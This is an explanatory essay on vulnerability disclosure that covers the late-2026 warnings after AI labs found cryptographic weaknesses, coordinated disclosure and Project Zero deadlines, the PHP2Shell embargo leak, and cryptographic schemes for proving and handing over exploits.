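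These figures are somewhat too pessimistic, because an attacker who finds the flaw still has to build an exploit. If that takes a week, the flaw only has to stay undiscovered for 7 days instead of 14, and the chance in the starting example rises from 2% to 8%. But the calculation assumes that every user installs the patch by the fourteenth day, which rarely happens.

Users do far better with a measure they can take before anyone finds the flaw. If they can switch off the right feature within a day of the proof, they have an 82% chance (e^(−0.2)) of beating all ten attackers.

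### When existence is enough

Knowing that an exploit exists is enough to act on when the remedy doesn't depend on the flaw. Someone can replace a whole component without knowing what is wrong with it, but needs the details to patch it. Cryptographic schemes are the clearest example. If the mathematics behind a scheme is weak, programmers can't fix it by correcting their implementation. Users may be able to choose longer keys, but otherwise they have to move to another scheme, which takes the same work whatever the weakness is.

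They do need to know that the new scheme doesn't share the weakness. A proof that an attack works on the old scheme can't show this, just as a proof about version 1.4 of the name-reading program couldn't show that version 1.3 was safe. Somebody who has seen the attack has to vouch for the new scheme.

Users also have to decide how quickly to replace a vulnerable scheme. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals would discover a secret attack on it at a combined rate of 0.2 per year. Users who replace the scheme in six months have a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of finishing before a rival finds the attack. For those who take four years, the probability is about 45%. If the rate were a tenth of that, four years would be safe enough for most purposes. Without the details, users can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

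### The warnings of late 2026

In December 2026, AI companies and the US government asked organisations to make such a replacement, but did not prove that an attack existed or name its target.

For two weeks in November, people speculated that an AI model had secretly broken widely used encryption, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Some falsely claimed on social media that it had broken RSA. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, the mathematics behind the main *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. One paper describes a quantum attack on two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other three contain results that support the security of lattice schemes.

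Anthropic had shown the results in advance to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. One member is Matthew Green, whose work on proofs of software exploits is discussed earlier. The panel called the quantum attack "galactic", meaning that its advantage is purely theoretical. Martin reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the standards' lowest security level, and that the papers offer no new way for ordinary computers to break widely used lattice schemes. Readers who couldn't follow the mathematics could rely on the opinion of named experts, which other cryptographers could check against the papers.

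Two days later, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a warning on a separate matter. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not consider these "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight large technology companies issued a statement in support.

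Many people took the warning to be about the lattice papers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented it as a response to them, while *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) noted that the connection was unclear and that the NSA had not changed its lattice-based recommendations. On 3 December, NIST (2026), which is responsible for US civilian cryptography standards, said it was confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the results "reported by Anthropic". *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that this seems to refer only to the published papers.

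On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) cleared up part of the confusion. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and offered no public proof.

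### What defenders did with so little

In its advisory, the NSA asks operators to list the public-key algorithms they use, update the systems that issue digital certificates, and work out what to do about equipment they can't patch. As Otto describes them, none of these steps requires knowledge of the new weaknesses. For systems that can't yet move to the post-quantum standards, the NSA suggests larger versions of some established algorithms as a stopgap.

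Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that encryption for data that must stay secret for years should be replaced first, because an adversary can record the traffic today and decrypt it after learning of an attack. Upgrading next year won't protect traffic that has already been recorded.

Digital signatures, which show that a website or software update is genuine, are harder to replace. A web browser trusts a small set of *root certificates*, and any site whose certificate traces back to one of them. Adding a post-quantum root prepares the browser for the change, but an attacker who can forge signatures under the old scheme can still impersonate a site as long as the browser also trusts the old root. Protection begins only when browsers stop trusting the old root, and by then every site that relied on it must have moved to a new one.

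Another precaution is to combine two schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. Martin reports that the review group recommended this after the lattice papers. It helps when only a small circle knows which scheme is weak, and it is already common. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the internet company Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, usually paired with an older algorithm.

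Some equipment can't switch to a different algorithm. Hurst suggests that buyers ask vendors how to change the algorithm a device uses to check its own software. If the change requires replacing the circuit board, buyers can still choose another product. The missing details matter more to people who already own the equipment, because they have to weigh the cost of new hardware against an attack of unknown difficulty.

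The NSA wanted its operators to accelerate their upgrades immediately, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommended a measured approach for most users. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), both countries' authorities aim to upgrade by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. That decision is expensive and informed by the details, so it is probably the best public evidence of how seriously to take the warning. A less alarming explanation is that the two companies had just publicly urged everyone to hurry and may have moved their dates to match their own advice.

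Soghoian worries that people will panic and migrate too fast. A rushed change costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Preparing for the year 2000 required a comparable upgrade, but people had years to plan and test it.

### What the announcements gave away

The companies' statement narrowed the search for the weaknesses. It ruled out NIST's post-quantum standards and the lattice papers, which directed attention to older cryptography. It also placed the weaknesses in "the underlying mathematics", so searchers knew not to look for a programming error in some popular library. Defenders needed the first fact to know where to move and the second to know that no patch was coming.

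The statement also revealed that two teams had succeeded separately, but not whether they had found the same weakness. Under the earlier search model, this suggests to other laboratories that a sufficiently strong AI model can find such weaknesses in a reasonable time. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Even the dates could help a rival estimate how capable a model has to be.

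Guidance about what to replace can disclose more than the announcement itself. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for with those it accepted as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography library, concluded that one family of algorithms was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst read the same list and was less sure, because the NSA's 2025 guidance had already favoured the same stopgaps. Matishak and Martin add that the advisory doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that the NSA had not approved any of them for national security systems.

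The public wording can't settle this disagreement, and Hurst argues that it doesn't need to, since both experts recommend the same migration. The disagreement does show that an agency can reveal less by repeating an existing list, because readers then can't tell whether a new attack has influenced its advice. Readers can learn something from an exception, however. Valsorda took it as a sign of how urgent the matter was that the NSA now permitted a combination of old and new algorithms it had previously advised against.

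Organisations that know the secret can also give it away by acting on it. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree openly on which algorithms to use, so anyone can see what a company's public servers support and when that changes. If a briefed company urgently removed one algorithm and left the others alone, observers would conclude that the exploit targets that algorithm. The company can hide the target by replacing all its algorithms on the same schedule, but that takes more work and delays the most urgent replacement.

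Changes by people who haven't been briefed are much less informative, because those people may only be reacting to the news. For example, Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a report that four bitcoin wallets, untouched since the network's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address within hours of the government's warning.

### What outsiders could not check

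Nobody outside the briefings could verify that the weaknesses existed. The official statements also omitted how much security the affected algorithms had lost and how much an attack would cost. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not cracked any encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Such an attack could be within reach of a rich government, or it could take decades.

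The people who could answer these questions were not free to, so the public had to choose between insiders' hints and well-informed outsiders' guesses. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", but could not share all the details (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Soghoian understands that those who know are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access if they talk. Other experts urged people not to read too much into the notices.

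A zero-knowledge proof would have removed some of this doubt, but it would have had to name the algorithm, which the companies did not do. It would also have been hard to construct, because nobody can demonstrate an attack by running it if it needs more computing power than anyone has yet applied to it. The companies would have had to prove something about part of the attack, or a smaller version of it, as Google did with a single point addition, and then persuade readers that their claim about the full attack followed.

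They could instead have let an independent panel examine the findings and publish an opinion, as Anthropic did with the lattice papers. Readers would have had to trust the panel's members, but would no longer have depended entirely on the companies and the government. A panel can also vouch for the replacement, which a proof of the attack can't do. But each reviewer might leak the secret, and a respected specialist's sudden interest in one algorithm could itself be a clue.

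### Withholding the attack and pausing the research

The argument for withholding the details is similar to Google's. Defenders can migrate without them, but an attacker with enough computing power could use them immediately. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data, hoping to read it later, so publishing the details would expose past messages, which migration can't protect.

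Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, accepts this argument but opposes extending it to the research itself. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time to assess and fix the problem. But people trust cryptography because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it. Mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research doesn't stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

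Anthropic and OpenAI approvingly cited Goldwasser's point about adversaries and did not mention any pause. The next day, Reuters reported that both companies and Google had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The report (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post) relies on two unnamed sources, one of whom said Anthropic paused in October. Google's work had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei confirms the government's request but writes that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

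According to the same Reuters report, the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. A first look has a drawback for defenders, because the NSA also breaks codes and might prefer to use a weakness before anyone fixes it.

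The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. Restricting access to a finished attack may not be enough to prevent this, so it makes sense for the companies to pause development briefly while they improve their security.

A long pause is harder to justify after the announcements of December. Other laboratories now know that AI models can find such weaknesses, and they would remain free to search while three American companies paused. Valsorda finds some reassurance in the lattice papers, because they show that a leading laboratory has been trying to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the schemes defenders are moving to, and that the best attack it has published is purely theoretical. If the companies stop trying, their failure to find anything worse will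 no longer be evidence that the new standards are sound.

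## How does coordinated disclosure handle the same flaw?

In late 2026, defenders had to plan around attacks without knowing the details. Under coordinated disclosure, at least the vendor has those details from the start. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) describes the process as working out, over and over, how to act on the information and whom else to inform, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

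### From private report to patch

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adapts its steps from ISO/IEC 30111, an international standard on how vendors handle vulnerabilities. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 29147, covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories.

Someone who found the overflow in the name-reading program would send its vendor the 200-character name, along with the version and the settings. If the finder can't reach the vendor, or if many vendors use the same code, the finder can send the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

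The vendor then validates the report by running the program on the 200-character name and watching it crash. This takes a few seconds and convinces the vendor as well as any zero-knowledge proof could. The report also gives the vendor the trigger, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide.

The next step is *triage*, in which the vendor decides which reports to deal with first. AI has made this harder by increasing the number of reports. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Between July and mid-October 2026, its security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

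The vendor writes and tests a patch, and the finder confirms that it works. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, reports several cases in which its researchers helped correct a vendor's first patch because it was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

Until the patch is ready, everyone under the embargo is relying on nobody else finding the flaw. In the rediscovery studies described earlier, the chance that someone else would find a flaw within about three months ranged from under 1% to about 20%.

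Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory with the patch, the finder often publishes a separate account, and users install the patch. CERT notes that the steps can repeat or happen out of order. For example, everyone who receives a report may need to validate it independently.

Some vendors never get past the first step. CERT/CC has found that many are unprepared for reports from outsiders, and compares newcomers' reactions to the stages of grief, starting with denial. The finder can then ask a coordinator for help or publish without the vendor's cooperation. An advisory without a patch can still tell users how to protect themselves. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser by advising people to use a different one, which was controversial at the time. CERT/CC notes that similar advice would be harder to follow if the flawed product were a car.

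Some flaws have no single vendor. CERT/CC published a note about a weakness shared by all machine-learning classifiers trained with gradient descent, a standard method. The method's inventors couldn't repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of which ones used it.

### A deadline instead of a proof

Researchers first wanted proofs of exploits because vendors ignored their reports. Project Zero deals with the same problem by setting a deadline. Its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when to publish, but many fixes took over six months and some never came.

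Project Zero now sends the vendor a full technical report and tells it when the report will become public:

| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Misses the deadline but commits to a fix within 14 more days | 30 days after the fix, and by day 120 at the latest |
| Has no fix ready or imminent after 90 days | Day 90 |
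| Says it won't fix the flaw | Without waiting for the deadline |

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90. The 30 days after a fix give users time to install it.

Both a proof and a deadline put pressure on the vendor, but a vendor can wait out a proof. Once the bad publicity passes, nothing more may happen unless somebody finds the flaw. With a deadline, a vendor who ignores the 200-character name knows that everyone will have it in 90 days. The vendor also has everything it needs to fix the flaw before then.

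Project Zero seldom has to publish a flaw before it is patched. By its count, 1,927 vulnerabilities were under the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more within the 14-day extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, without a patch. It also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. It doesn't name either vendor, and other things may have changed during those years, but the deadlines probably helped, given the contrast with Project Zero's earlier experience.

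The threat to publish works partly because it comes from Google. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize the bugs it reports at the expense of bugs reported without a deadline. A lone researcher can set the same deadline, but a vendor may threaten to sue or doubt that the researcher will keep to it.

One objection to publishing an unpatched flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero replies that its reports usually cover only one part of the chain of flaws that a real attack needs. It argues that anyone able to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. A patch also tends to follow soon after a missed deadline. This argument depends on exploits being hard to build, so it weakens as AI makes them easier to build.

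### Project Zero's existence notices

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero added an early public notice to its process. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) announced the policy for Project Zero and called it a trial. The public learns only that the product has a flaw, while the vendor gets a full private report and can start on a patch.

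The main reason for the notices is a delay that Willis calls the *upstream patch gap*. A graphics chip maker may fix a flaw in its driver, but phone users stay vulnerable until each phone maker adds the fix to its own software. Phone makers who see a notice know to ask the chip maker about it. Project Zero usually declines requests to send them the report itself, because sharing reports more widely has led to leaks and slower patches.

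Outsiders can't check a notice when it appears, so they have to trust Google until the technical report becomes public, normally within about four months. A false notice would therefore soon embarrass Google. The notice also contains less information than a proof of existence would, because it omits the version, the effect and the conditions.

#### Do the notices help attackers?

Willis argues that the notices do not help attackers, since they contain nothing that would "materially assist discovery". People already assume that complicated software has flaws. Project Zero gives the example of a researcher announcing a vulnerability in Android's media server, and considers the announcement of no material use to an attacker.

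In the earlier search model, this means that p is already close to 1, which is reasonable for the products on Project Zero's list. But a notice can also draw searchers to a product, and even a modest effect could matter over a long embargo. At RAND's baseline rediscovery rate of 0.00016 per day, a flaw has a 99% chance of surviving a 42-day embargo. For the chance to fall to 90%, attackers' combined rate would have to reach

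ln(1/0.9) / 42 ≈ 0.0025 per day,

which is about fifteen times the baseline. A notice that attracted a few serious searchers could have that effect, whereas one that merely reminded them that Apple's software has bugs would not.

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked that the change puts more pressure on vendors but worried that notices without any indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

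#### What has happened since

Google Project Zero tracks the notices on its *Reporting Transparency* page. On 3 November 2026, the page's list for that year contained 44 open reports, 57 closed ones and 6 that vendors had not fixed by the deadline. Half of the closed reports were closed within 42 days.

The list contains no evidence that notices make vendors faster. Of the 46 reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out, vendors had fixed 37 (80%) in time, compared with 85% in the decade before the trial. The sample is small and the mix of products has changed, so the lower rate isn't evidence that notices slow vendors down either.

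Willis's main aim was to get finished fixes to users sooner, and the list contains even less evidence about that. It has a column for the date each fix first reached a user's device, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports. In the other 11, the fix reached a user the day the vendor released it, so there was no upstream gap to close.

Five of the six overdue reports concern Android or Google's Pixel phones, including three from March. The notices expose Google's delays as well as other vendors', although Google still has a conflict of interest.

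The list also discloses a pattern that no single notice would. Of the 44 open reports, 25 concern Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes image files. Attackers already knew to look there, but 25 unpatched flaws in one component, many of them reported on the same day, suggest that somebody has found a productive way to search it. Project Zero could hide this pattern by publishing only the vendor's name, but companies that use the affected component would then have less reason to pay attention.

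The tracker doesn't record whether anyone has used a notice to find a flaw. The best available evidence comes from an embargo that failed in October 2026.

### How embargoes fail

An embargo can fail even if everyone keeps it, because the patch itself may reveal the flaw. Many open-source projects develop patches in public. Anyone can see the new length check in the name-reading program and work out what happened without it, even if the project describes the change as routine maintenance. Project Zero considers a public source patch usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study patches to important software. Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (May 2026) discusses the Copy Fail episode, in which a public fix revealed a flaw this way.

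The embargo on two PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, failed mainly because people talked about them. The more serious flaw let a stranger run code on the server. If a web request reached PHP's memory limit while PHP was preparing data, PHP could leave that data half-prepared and later treat it as valid.

PHP's developers had noticed signs of this problem in 2024. They knew of several possible fixes, each with drawbacks, but of no way to exploit the flaw. The security team needed consensus to choose a fix, couldn't agree, and let the work stall for months. In August 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, working in a programme run by OpenAI, reported a working attack, and the fix became the PHP Foundation's top security priority. The developers had lacked urgency rather than information. A proof that an exploit existed might have created that urgency, if they had connected it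 with the problem they already knew about.

The secret then held for about two months:

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the flaw |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports it too |
| 16 October | The software supplier Chainguard hears that something is coming in PHP and finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit it |
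| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers begin circulating online |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed builds |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's planned time for releasing the patches |

After the leak, PHP moved the planned release from 22 October to 21 October. Poireault (2026) treats 21 October as the original date in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, but the PHP Foundation writes that the leak came two days before the target date.

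#### One night with a hint

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives an account from Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, which supplies ready-made builds of open-source software. Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told the company only that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the same issue using its own tools and a leading AI model, given a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. The researcher's remark was effectively an existence notice, and it disclosed less than Project Zero's notices do because it didn't identify a part of PHP.

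Katie Moussouris, who helped organise the secret work on Kaminsky's DNS flaw in 2008, draws the lesson that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) argues that the research community has become too large for Kaminsky's approach of politely asking everyone to keep quiet.

This is strong evidence that a bare hint can be enough, but it doesn't show how much the hint contributed. Chainguard might have found the flaw on any night it searched PHP with the same model, since three other teams had found it in August. The hint gave the company a reason to search PHP that evening and probably to expect something serious. A criminal with the same model could have done the same. Willis's reply to critics therefore looks weaker for flaws that a leading AI model can find overnight. A notice can lead someone to such a flaw without containing a technical clue, because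 the flaw's only protection was that few people had looked.

#### The leak

On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' catalogue numbers, which were supposed to stay secret until the patches came out. The user wrote that both flaws let an attacker take over a server, affected versions back to PHP 5, and would become public on 22 October. The post gave a target, a range of versions and an effect, much like the statement in a proof of existence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user didn't know about the restrictions.

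PHP confirmed that patches were coming, so no proof was needed. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating an attack. The EU's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't patch immediately to consider disconnecting internet-facing applications from public networks. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

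Chainguard then published its fixed builds more than six hours before the coordinated release. Lorenc says several security companies had confirmed seeing exploits in use. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, denies this and says people were only probing. Barnes agrees with Adermann and adds that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end one. Anyone who used Chainguard's builds gained six hours of protection, but attackers could compare the old builds with the new ones while everyone who relied on other suppliers still had no patch.

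Nobody has shown where the 17 October attempt came from. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) attributes the observation to Amazon. The attempt came three days before the public leak, so either details of the flaw had already got out or somebody had found it independently.

Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that website owners had largely avoided the wave of mass hacks people had feared. The public knew about the flaws for less than a day before PHP's planned release, and many operators used that time to prepare. If someone had published a proof that an exploit existed without reporting the flaws to the vendor, operators would have had no release to prepare for.

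#### Why large embargoes leak

Each new finder, supplier and hosting company that joins an embargo is another possible leak. Adermann puts the number of vendors working to the PHP embargo at close to 100. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of leaking and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

compared with about 3% for an embargo of three. The organisers can't simply keep the group small, because suppliers who are left out will have no patched builds ready on the day the details become public. AI adds to the problem when several teams find the same flaw, since each team has to join the embargo too.

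### From publication to attack

Even a successful embargo protects only people who install the patch quickly. Searchlight Cyber, the security company that found a flaw called wp2shell, writes that attackers were exploiting it less than two days after the patch. This is a single case, reported by a company that advertises early warnings. Its customers had heard about the flaw more than two days before the patch existed, which gave them a head start over other users and increased the number of people who knew about it.

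PHP2Shell gave defenders even less time to patch. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity shortly after the patch release. Attackers who start this soon can reach systems on a monthly update schedule before they are patched. Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix to publish technical details, but the delay helps little if attackers can work out the details from the patch.

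This weakens one argument for coordinated disclosure, that users are safe once the vendor has a patch. It doesn't make a proof of existence more attractive, because a vendor given only a proof has to find the flaw first and then faces the same race against attackers.

### What European law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and, where necessary, how to protect themselves.

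The duty applies only when there is evidence that a malicious person has used an exploit on somebody else's system. A researcher's private report isn't such evidence, and neither is a public proof that an exploit exists. For commercial vendors, a disagreement like the one between Lorenc and Adermann over what counts as exploitation can now determine whether a 24-hour deadline has started to run.

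Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to provide an address for vulnerability reports, adopt a policy on coordinated disclosure and fix vulnerabilities without delay. If a vendor doesn't respond, the finder will be able to cite a legal duty, which should reduce the need for public pressure.

### The options compared

A finder can combine several ways of handling a flaw. Project Zero joins its notices to private reports, and Anthropic's hash commitments of April 2026 covered unpatched flaws that it was also reporting privately as its disclosure process allowed. The table shows what each option does by itself:

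| Option | What the vendor learns | What users learn | What attackers learn | Who can check the claim | Can a patch begin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| Private report | All the details | Nothing until publication | Nothing, unless it leaks | The vendor | Yes |
| Hash commitment | That somebody has committed to a document | The same | The same | Nobody until the author reveals the document | No |
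| Existence notice | That its product reportedly has a flaw | Which product to watch | Which product to search | Nobody, from the notice alone | Only after the vendor finds the flaw |
| Proof of existence | The target, conditions and effect | The same | The same, with certainty that a search can succeed | Anyone, if the proof system and statement are sound | Only after the vendor finds the flaw |
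| Full publication | All the details | All the details | All the details, often before a patch | Anyone with the skill to test it | Yes |

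## Can the proof be combined with handing over the details?

A researcher can send the vendor a private report and also publish a proof that the exploit exists. Whoever found the overflow in the name-reading program could email the vendor the 200-character name and post a proof the same day. The vendor could then start on a patch while everybody else saw only the proof. This answers the objection that a proof doesn't give the vendor the details needed to fix the bug. The other objection stands, because attackers would still learn the target, the conditions and the effect from the public statement.

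Users would also have to take the handover on trust. They could check that the researcher has an exploit, but not that the vendor received it, or that the researcher emailed that exploit and not a weaker one. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) describes this problem in the sale of chip designs, where a seller could prove something about one design and deliver another. To prevent this, the seller commits to a design, proves things about that design, and opens the commitment at the handover.

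### Encrypting the exploit for the vendor

*Verifiable encryption* lets a researcher hand over an exploit in public without revealing its details. The researcher encrypts the exploit under the vendor's public key, so that only the vendor's private key can decrypt it, and publishes the ciphertext with a proof that it contains a working exploit.

Cryptographers had a general method by the late 1990s. It is easiest to follow when the secret is a single number, such as the private key k behind an elliptic-curve public key P = kG. The prover picks a random number r, publishes R = rG, and encrypts r and r + k separately for the recipient. The verifier chooses one of the two ciphertexts, and the prover opens it. The verifier checks that rG = R or that (r + k)G = R + P, depending on which number was revealed. Either number alone looks random and reveals nothing about k, but the recipient can decrypt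 the other one and subtract r from r + k to get k.

To cheat the recipient, the prover has to spoil one ciphertext and hope the verifier chooses the other, which works half the time. The recipient needs only one honest round to recover k, so the prover has to succeed in every round. Over 128 rounds, the chance of that is 2⁻¹²⁸.

For a software exploit, a zkVM can prove that the exploit works and encrypt it for the vendor in one run. The guest program feeds the secret input to the target, checks for the crash, encrypts the same input under the vendor's key and commits the ciphertext. tripster-hackers' *zkTripster*, a prototype for programs on Ethereum, similarly proposes encrypting inside the proof, but with a time lock instead of the vendor's key.

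Anyone can now confirm that the vendor has what it needs to reproduce the crash. But the ciphertext is also public, so anyone who steals the vendor's private key before users have patched gets a working exploit. Some developers would rather not send the exploit at all. In *zkPoEX*, another Ethereum prototype, the developer zkoranges warns that exploit code can leak through a compromised inbox, a carelessly forwarded email or an insider, and that thieves could then empty a contract before its owners fix it. Encryption protects the exploit if the inbox is compromised, but an insider could still leak it because the people who write the patch have to see it.

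The vendor may also need more than the exploit. The 200-character name gives the vendor the trigger, and a debugger can show roughly where the crash happens, but the vendor still has to find the cause. The researcher can encrypt a written explanation along with the exploit, but the guest can test only the input, so the proof would verify even if the explanation were wrong. The researcher could also include a suggested patch and have the guest check that the patched program survives the exploit, though a patch that only blocked names of exactly 200 characters would pass that check.

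### Convincing only the vendor

A researcher who doesn't want to inform attackers can make a proof that only the vendor has reason to believe. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, by Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, introduced the idea in 1996. The researcher proves the statement "either I know an input that crashes version 1.4, or I know the vendor's private key". The proof hides which half is true, as in the proofs about lists of programs described earlier.

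The vendor knows that nobody else has its private key, so it concludes that the researcher has an exploit. An outsider can't conclude this, because the vendor could have produced the same proof with its own key. If the vendor forwards the proof to a journalist or a criminal, the recipient still has only the vendor's word that the exploit exists.

Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch (2003) explain that blackmail was part of the original motivation. With an older kind of signature, checking required the signer's help, but signers couldn't tell whom they were really convincing. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures*, by the same three authors, proposes a signature that others can check only with the designated person's help.

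A proof of this kind keeps the statement from the public as long as the vendor doesn't repeat it, and a leak would produce only a rumour. But the researcher can't use the proof to warn users or pressure a vendor who ignores it. It is mainly useful for opening a negotiation, since a researcher willing to hand over the exploit immediately can convince the vendor with the exploit itself.

### Trading the exploit for a payment

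To end the standoff over bounties, Green and colleagues suggest that the vendor check a proof, settle the amount and put the money in escrow until the researcher delivers the exploit. A *zero-knowledge contingent payment* replaces the escrow agent with a blockchain. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed it in 2011 and describes it in an announcement published by Bitcoin Core (2016). Applied to the name-reading program, it would go as follows:

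1. The vendor writes a checking program that accepts any input that crashes version 1.4.
2. The researcher encrypts the 200-character name with a random key k. The vendor receives the ciphertext c, the hash y of the key, and a proof that the key behind y decrypts c to an input the checker accepts.
3. The vendor verifies the proof and posts a Bitcoin payment that the researcher can collect only by publishing a number whose hash is y. If the researcher doesn't collect it within, say, a day, the vendor can take the money back.
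4. The researcher publishes k and collects the payment. The vendor uses k to decrypt c.

Everyone can see k on the blockchain, so c has to stay private. If a researcher had already posted c to show good faith, collecting the payment would reveal the exploit to everyone.

Maxwell made the first such payment in 2016, buying the solution to a 16 × 16 Sudoku for 0.10 bitcoin. The proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop. Paypub, an alternative, shows the buyer a random sample of the goods instead of a proof. This works for a large archive of documents but not for an exploit 200 characters long.

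The Sudoku software had a security flaw. Its proof system needed shared parameters, and the buyer generated them because a seller who generated them could forge proofs. In 2017, *Zero-Knowledge Contingent Payments Revisited*, by Campanelli, Gennaro and colleagues, showed that a dishonest buyer could choose parameters that made the seller's proof leak information. The researchers wrote code that let a buyer learn the value of a Sudoku cell without paying. A vendor could try to learn part of an exploit the same way. The seller can prevent this by checking the parameters, or the two sides can generate them together.

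Campanelli and colleagues raise another problem that applies directly to proofs of existence. A company about to release a product might gain a lot just from learning that it contains a bug, because it could delay the release. In the protocol above, the vendor learns this in step 2 and can then end the exchange without paying.

One solution uses two hash functions chosen so that nobody can find an input to the first and an input to the second that give the same result. The researcher proves that either "I have a working exploit, and y is the first hash of a number I know" or "y is the second hash of a number I know". The researcher can collect the payment only with a number whose first hash is y. A researcher with no exploit can produce a valid proof but can never collect, so the vendor learns whether the exploit exists only when the payment is collected. Such a researcher can still tie up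 the vendor's money until the refund date.

### Opening the details on a set date

With *time-lock encryption*, anyone can read the exploit after a chosen date. One method hides the key behind a long chain of calculations, such as squaring a number billions of times. Each step needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't shorten the wait. A faster computer does, which makes the opening date only approximate.

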